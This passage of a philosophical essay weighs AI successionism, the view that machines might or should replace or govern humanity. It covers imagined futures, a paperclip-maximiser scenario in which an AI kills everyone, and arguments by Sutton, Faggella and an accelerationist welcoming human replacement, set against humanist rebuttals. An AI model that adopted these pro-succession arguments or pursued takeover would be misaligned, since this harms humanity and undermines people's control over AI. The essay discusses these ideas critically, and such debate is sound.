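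Leahy seems closest to Ben, and Verdon sounds like Clara when he hopes for a future that includes people. David resembles the philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists described in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, who want humanity to disappear and leave no similar creatures behind. Adam Kirsch argued in his book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which Meilaender, Haught and colleagues discussed in the magazine Commonweal, that radical environmentalists and transhumanists both welcome the end of humanity's reign. But the environmentalists condemn the technology that any AI successor would need, so someone can want humanity to end without being a successionist.

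The four people would judge five possible futures roughly like this:

| Future | Ben | Anna | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive but never leave Earth | Good | A waste | Half of what she wants | Good if they are happy |
| Happy, conscious machines replace humans | A disaster | Good | Depends on what she values more | Good |
| Unconscious machines replace humans | A disaster | Good, if only intelligence counts | Depends on what she values more | Worthless |
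| People change by consent until nobody would call them human | Unclear | Good if they get smarter | Probably good | Good if they are happy |
| Humans survive but AI governs | Depends on what flourishing requires | Good if intelligence spreads | Depends on what flourishing requires | Good if they are happy |

Clara's answers are less safe for humanity than they look. Suppose she gives human survival 1,000 points and each star system with intelligent inhabitants 1 point. If humans survive and never leave the solar system, she counts 1,001 points. If machines replace them and settle a million systems, she counts a million, so she should prefer human extinction even though she values humans for themselves. Even if she gave human survival a billion points, settling more systems could eventually outweigh it, because the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. She could avoid this conclusion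 by giving each additional system fewer points than the last, or by refusing to trade people's lives for star systems at all.

Humanism and successionism are compatible as usually defined, because a person can value human survival for its own sake and still value something else more.

### Futures with and without humans

Anna would be disappointed if humanity never left Earth, but Ben might not mind. He would still have a practical reason to build spaceships, since the Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

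*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), which the blogger Scott Alexander published twelve days before the Leahy debate came out, compares two ways machines might replace people. In his optimistic story, AIs resemble science-fiction robots, with recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully beside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy. The humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. The AIs remember them fondly and make genuine art, though humans couldn't understand it.

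In the pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it studies physics only to make paperclips faster. It also destroys the records of human history to use their atoms.

If Anna values only intelligence, she has no objection to the paperclip maker, which is extremely intelligent. Hardly anyone accepts this, not even most people who call themselves successionists. They seem to value consciousness, or a rich mental life, and to expect it to come with intelligence. Alexander isn't sure it will, because consciousness might accompany only a few of the useful ways to process information. He notes that existing AIs have nothing like the brain waves that seem closely linked to consciousness in humans.

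Alexander would also want the successors to be separate individuals who care about art, science and philosophy. David would ask why the art matters if they are happy without it. That is a fair question, but David would then have to be satisfied with a galaxy of contented machines that do nothing.

Alexander would object to machines replacing people by force, even if they had everything on his list. He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and have hopes and dreams, but he thinks people should fight back because humans have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace people by force.

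This objection depends on how humanity ends, which is not a factor in either Anna's values or Ben's. If people simply stopped having children, nobody's right to life would be violated, but Ben would still think something terrible had happened.

The future in which people change themselves is harder for Ben. Suppose each generation freely makes small improvements to its bodies and minds until, after a few thousand years, its descendants have no biological parts. Nobody has died early, and all parents have recognised their own children. Ben has to decide whether he wanted to preserve the species, the people alive today, or an unbroken line of descendants. Consent doesn't completely settle the matter, because parents who alter their children are consenting on someone else's behalf.

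Some people hope to avoid replacement by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will work, because people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, he writes, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with AI in general, people who merged with it would also fall behind machines. Ben could reasonably reply that he wanted people to survive, not to outperform machines.

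### When humans survive but AI governs

AI leaders argued publicly about the last future in the table in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

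Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Mills reported these remarks as criticism of a worldview that some people associate with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable for AI to carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating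 slogans about human control without changing their products.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Some of them fit his distinction well, such as his comment in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using human values. That fits less easily, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

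None of these positions requires anyone to die, so the quarrel was about control and not about successionism in the sense of replacing humanity. One critic of successionism treats control and replacement as separate varieties of the same idea, one about who steers the future and the other about who is there to experience it. The distinction is useful because a person can accept one and reject the other. Elon Musk has predicted that humans living with superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador is alive and apparently happy, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

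Whether Ben objects to life under AI government depends on whether he thinks people can flourish without governing themselves. Leahy presumably would object if nobody had asked them, since he wants humanity to choose its own future. Leahy would have less reason to object if people voted for AI government, at least while they could still vote it out.

Control also affects survival in practice, because people who can't overrule or replace the AI that governs them live only as long as it lets them. Some people want to keep control for that reason. But human rulers can be dangerous too, so someone who cared only about survival might give up control if they thought a nuclear war between human governments was likely enough.

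### The case for a worthy successor

The most famous accusation against humanists came from Google co-founder Larry Page. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk agreed that he was "pro-human". The word, more often spelled "speciesist", comes from arguments about animals and describes someone who gives a creature's interests less weight only because of its species.

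Page's charge has a serious argument behind it. If people matter because they can think, feel and care about each other, then a machine that could do the same would matter too, whatever it was made of, and one that did so far better might matter more. Anyone who still preferred humans would have to explain how this differs from preferring their own race.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In 2015 he had asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

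Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues for building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. This standard is stricter than welcoming whatever AI comes next, because an AI could fail to meet it. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York, which Sigal Samuel described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have forms of bliss that humans can't imagine.

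Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This seems a poor consolation even on successionist terms, since the paperclip maker might also have learned from human writing.

The argument against speciesism also proves less than Sutton needs. If machines matter as much as people, killing either requires a very good reason. A stranger who is happier and cleverer than you isn't entitled to your house, let alone your life. The argument is stronger when people are choosing which minds to create, because none of those minds already has a claim to exist. Ben would have to explain why the next billion minds should be human if machines could have better lives.

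Matthew Barnett draws a gentler conclusion from the same starting point. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he writes that AIs trained on human data will probably share many human moral concepts, and that even AIs with different preferences will probably be conscious. He would bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as people do with children who don't share all their values. Humans could accept sharing the future in this way without agreeing to disappear, though the comparison with children is a little uncomfortable, since children normally outlive their parents.

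Page and Sutton made their remarks before Leahy debated Verdon, and Faggella is not known to have been responding to the debate. Samuel discusses Verdon's movement in her article, but she quotes his writing about e/acc rather than what he said to Leahy.

### Would a superintelligence have boring goals?

In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an accelerationist who writes as lumpenspace defended a bolder view than Faggella's. He put the chance that AI would leave no biological humans at close to 30%, probably within about two generations. He considered this outcome fine, and preferred to say that humans would be "superseded" rather than eliminated. He put the chance that nothing of value would exist at close to zero.

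Shapira asked whether he was on Beff Jezos's team. He answered that he was on "Team Intelligence" and didn't care much about thermodynamics. Neither man mentioned Leahy.

Lumpenspace asked Shapira to imagine *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, looking at a picture of a modern city or museum. He said it would be terrified. He was glad such creatures hadn't managed to "align" their descendants, meaning to make them keep the old goals, because there would then be less art and more murder. He suggested that people horrified by a superintelligence's actions might be making the same mistake.

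The comparison weakens the claim that today's values are the best possible. But lumpenspace likes museums because he is one of the descendants. A paperclip-making AI that could appreciate its own work would presumably be just as glad that humans hadn't stopped it. Shapira added that values can change only so far before they break. He guessed that at least a fifth of all humans who ever lived would approve of modern life overall, even if they hated parts of it. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified, and neither could check his guess.

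Both men agreed that a universe of paperclips would be worthless, and Shapira was even open to worthy successors in principle. They disagreed about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Shapira accepts it. He thinks a program that is superhumanly good at planning could make paperclips forever, and wouldn't get bored unless somebody had built it to.

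Lumpenspace replied that no such program will exist. Cats have more varied goals than ants, and people have more varied goals than cats and can also reconsider them. He thought it absurd to imagine a creature with godlike means and "insect-like ends". He also argued that an AI that wants intelligence will become smarter than one that wants paperclips, and will therefore outcompete it.

Shapira had a good answer to the argument from competition. An AI that wants paperclips has a strong reason to become as intelligent as possible first, because intelligence would help it defeat its rivals. It could put clever guards at the edges of its territory and fill the middle with paperclips. Competition might therefore favour AIs that seek intelligence without favouring those that value it for its own sake. The distinction between instrumental and terminal value thus applies to what the AI values too.

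Lumpenspace doubted that the difference lasts, arguing that nature keeps turning means into ends. He gave the example of people who use contraception but still want sex. This shows that a mind can end up with goals its makers didn't intend, but not that the new goals will be interesting. It should also worry anyone who thinks they can predict what an AI will want.

### Humanist replies

Samuel's main reply to successionists is that value is "always value to someone". No cosmic standard requires people to make way for something better, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to Faggella's appeal to what matters cosmically, but it is weaker if the successors are conscious, because their lives would then be valuable to them. Successionists would still need a further argument to show that those lives should come at the expense of human ones.

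Samuel concedes that classical humanism offers no good way to decide which changes people should accept. At the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Pope Leo has written of a duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel thinks such answers are not enough, because humans have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed their diet, which reshaped their jaws. She wants a new humanism that helps people choose between changes. Until someone supplies one, Ben has no clear answer about people who gradually stop being human.

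The critic who separates steering the future from experiencing it uses a parable to make a more patient version of Leahy's complaint about growth. Somebody who loves forests meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the trees with plastic ones that are greener and have more of any other quality the forest lover can name. The offer is absurd because nobody can list everything they like about a forest. Happiness and love are even harder to define, so anyone who maximises a definition of them will probably lose something important.

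A commenter thought the critic's choice of plastic made the argument too easy. A better forest might have trees as tall as redwoods, with walkways between them and no mosquitoes. Loggers have already changed most American forests for the worse, so the ones people love now are hardly sacred. The commenter is right that "different from now" doesn't mean "worse". But the commenter wanted this forest to exist somewhere, not everywhere, and replacing all of humanity could not be limited in that way.

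The critic also said that people don't have to prove they deserve their place in the world before defending it. The commenter answered that the founders of AI companies could say the same about their plans, and so could an AI that wanted the whole universe. If all desires are equally good, the strongest party gets its way, and that will eventually be the AI. If some desires are better than others, machines might have the better ones.

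There is a position between these two, since people can be partial to humanity and still accept limits that apply to everyone. Most parents, for example, put their own children first without believing that they may rob other people's children. The commenter had anticipated something like this and pointed out that humans could lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights.

Suppose humans earn 90% of the world's income and their income grows by 2% a year, while AI companies that no human owns earn the other 10% and grow by 20%. After 40 years, humans have more than twice their original income but only about 1.3% of the total. If the AI companies want land and electricity, people may no longer be able to afford enough of either, even though nobody has stolen from them. A humanist who wants to prevent this has to defend more than people's right not to have their property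 stolen.

### Why successionist ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why anyone would find successionism attractive. He starts with the distress of people who build AI while believing it may be very dangerous. They want to think of themselves as good and don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. They also grew up believing that technology makes life better, and it saddens them to expect that machines will soon surpass everything they are proud of.

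People try out many stories in this situation, and the ones that relieve the distress are more likely to spread. Kulveit thinks a successful story will let AI developers see themselves as heroes and believe that the future will be good. Successionism can do both by presenting the replacement of humanity as an achievement instead of a disaster. It draws on older ideas, including contempt for human failings and the belief that history has a direction. Kulveit considers successionism one of the less common solutions. Developers can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it's better for the good guys to build AGI first.

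Kulveit doesn't mention Leahy's debate, and he sets aside whether successionism is true, although he believes it is false and dangerous. Several readers objected that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. One noted that somebody could explain the fear of AI in the same way, since people are flattered to know a terrible secret that most others have missed. If that explanation doesn't show that AI is safe, then Kulveit's explanation of successionism doesn't show that succession would be bad.

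Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described, and that questions about ultimate value are so hard that clever people can find impressive reasons for almost any answer. They may therefore choose the answer that suits them. That is a reason to check successionists' arguments more carefully, especially when they work for AI companies, but it doesn't replace checking them.

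Another reader thought that many successionists simply expect progress to be good and never feel the fear that Kulveit describes. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among people close to AI development. Samuel met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium, but an organiser would invite such people to an event about AI whatever had led them to their views. Asking successionists how they felt about AI before they changed their minds would be more informative.
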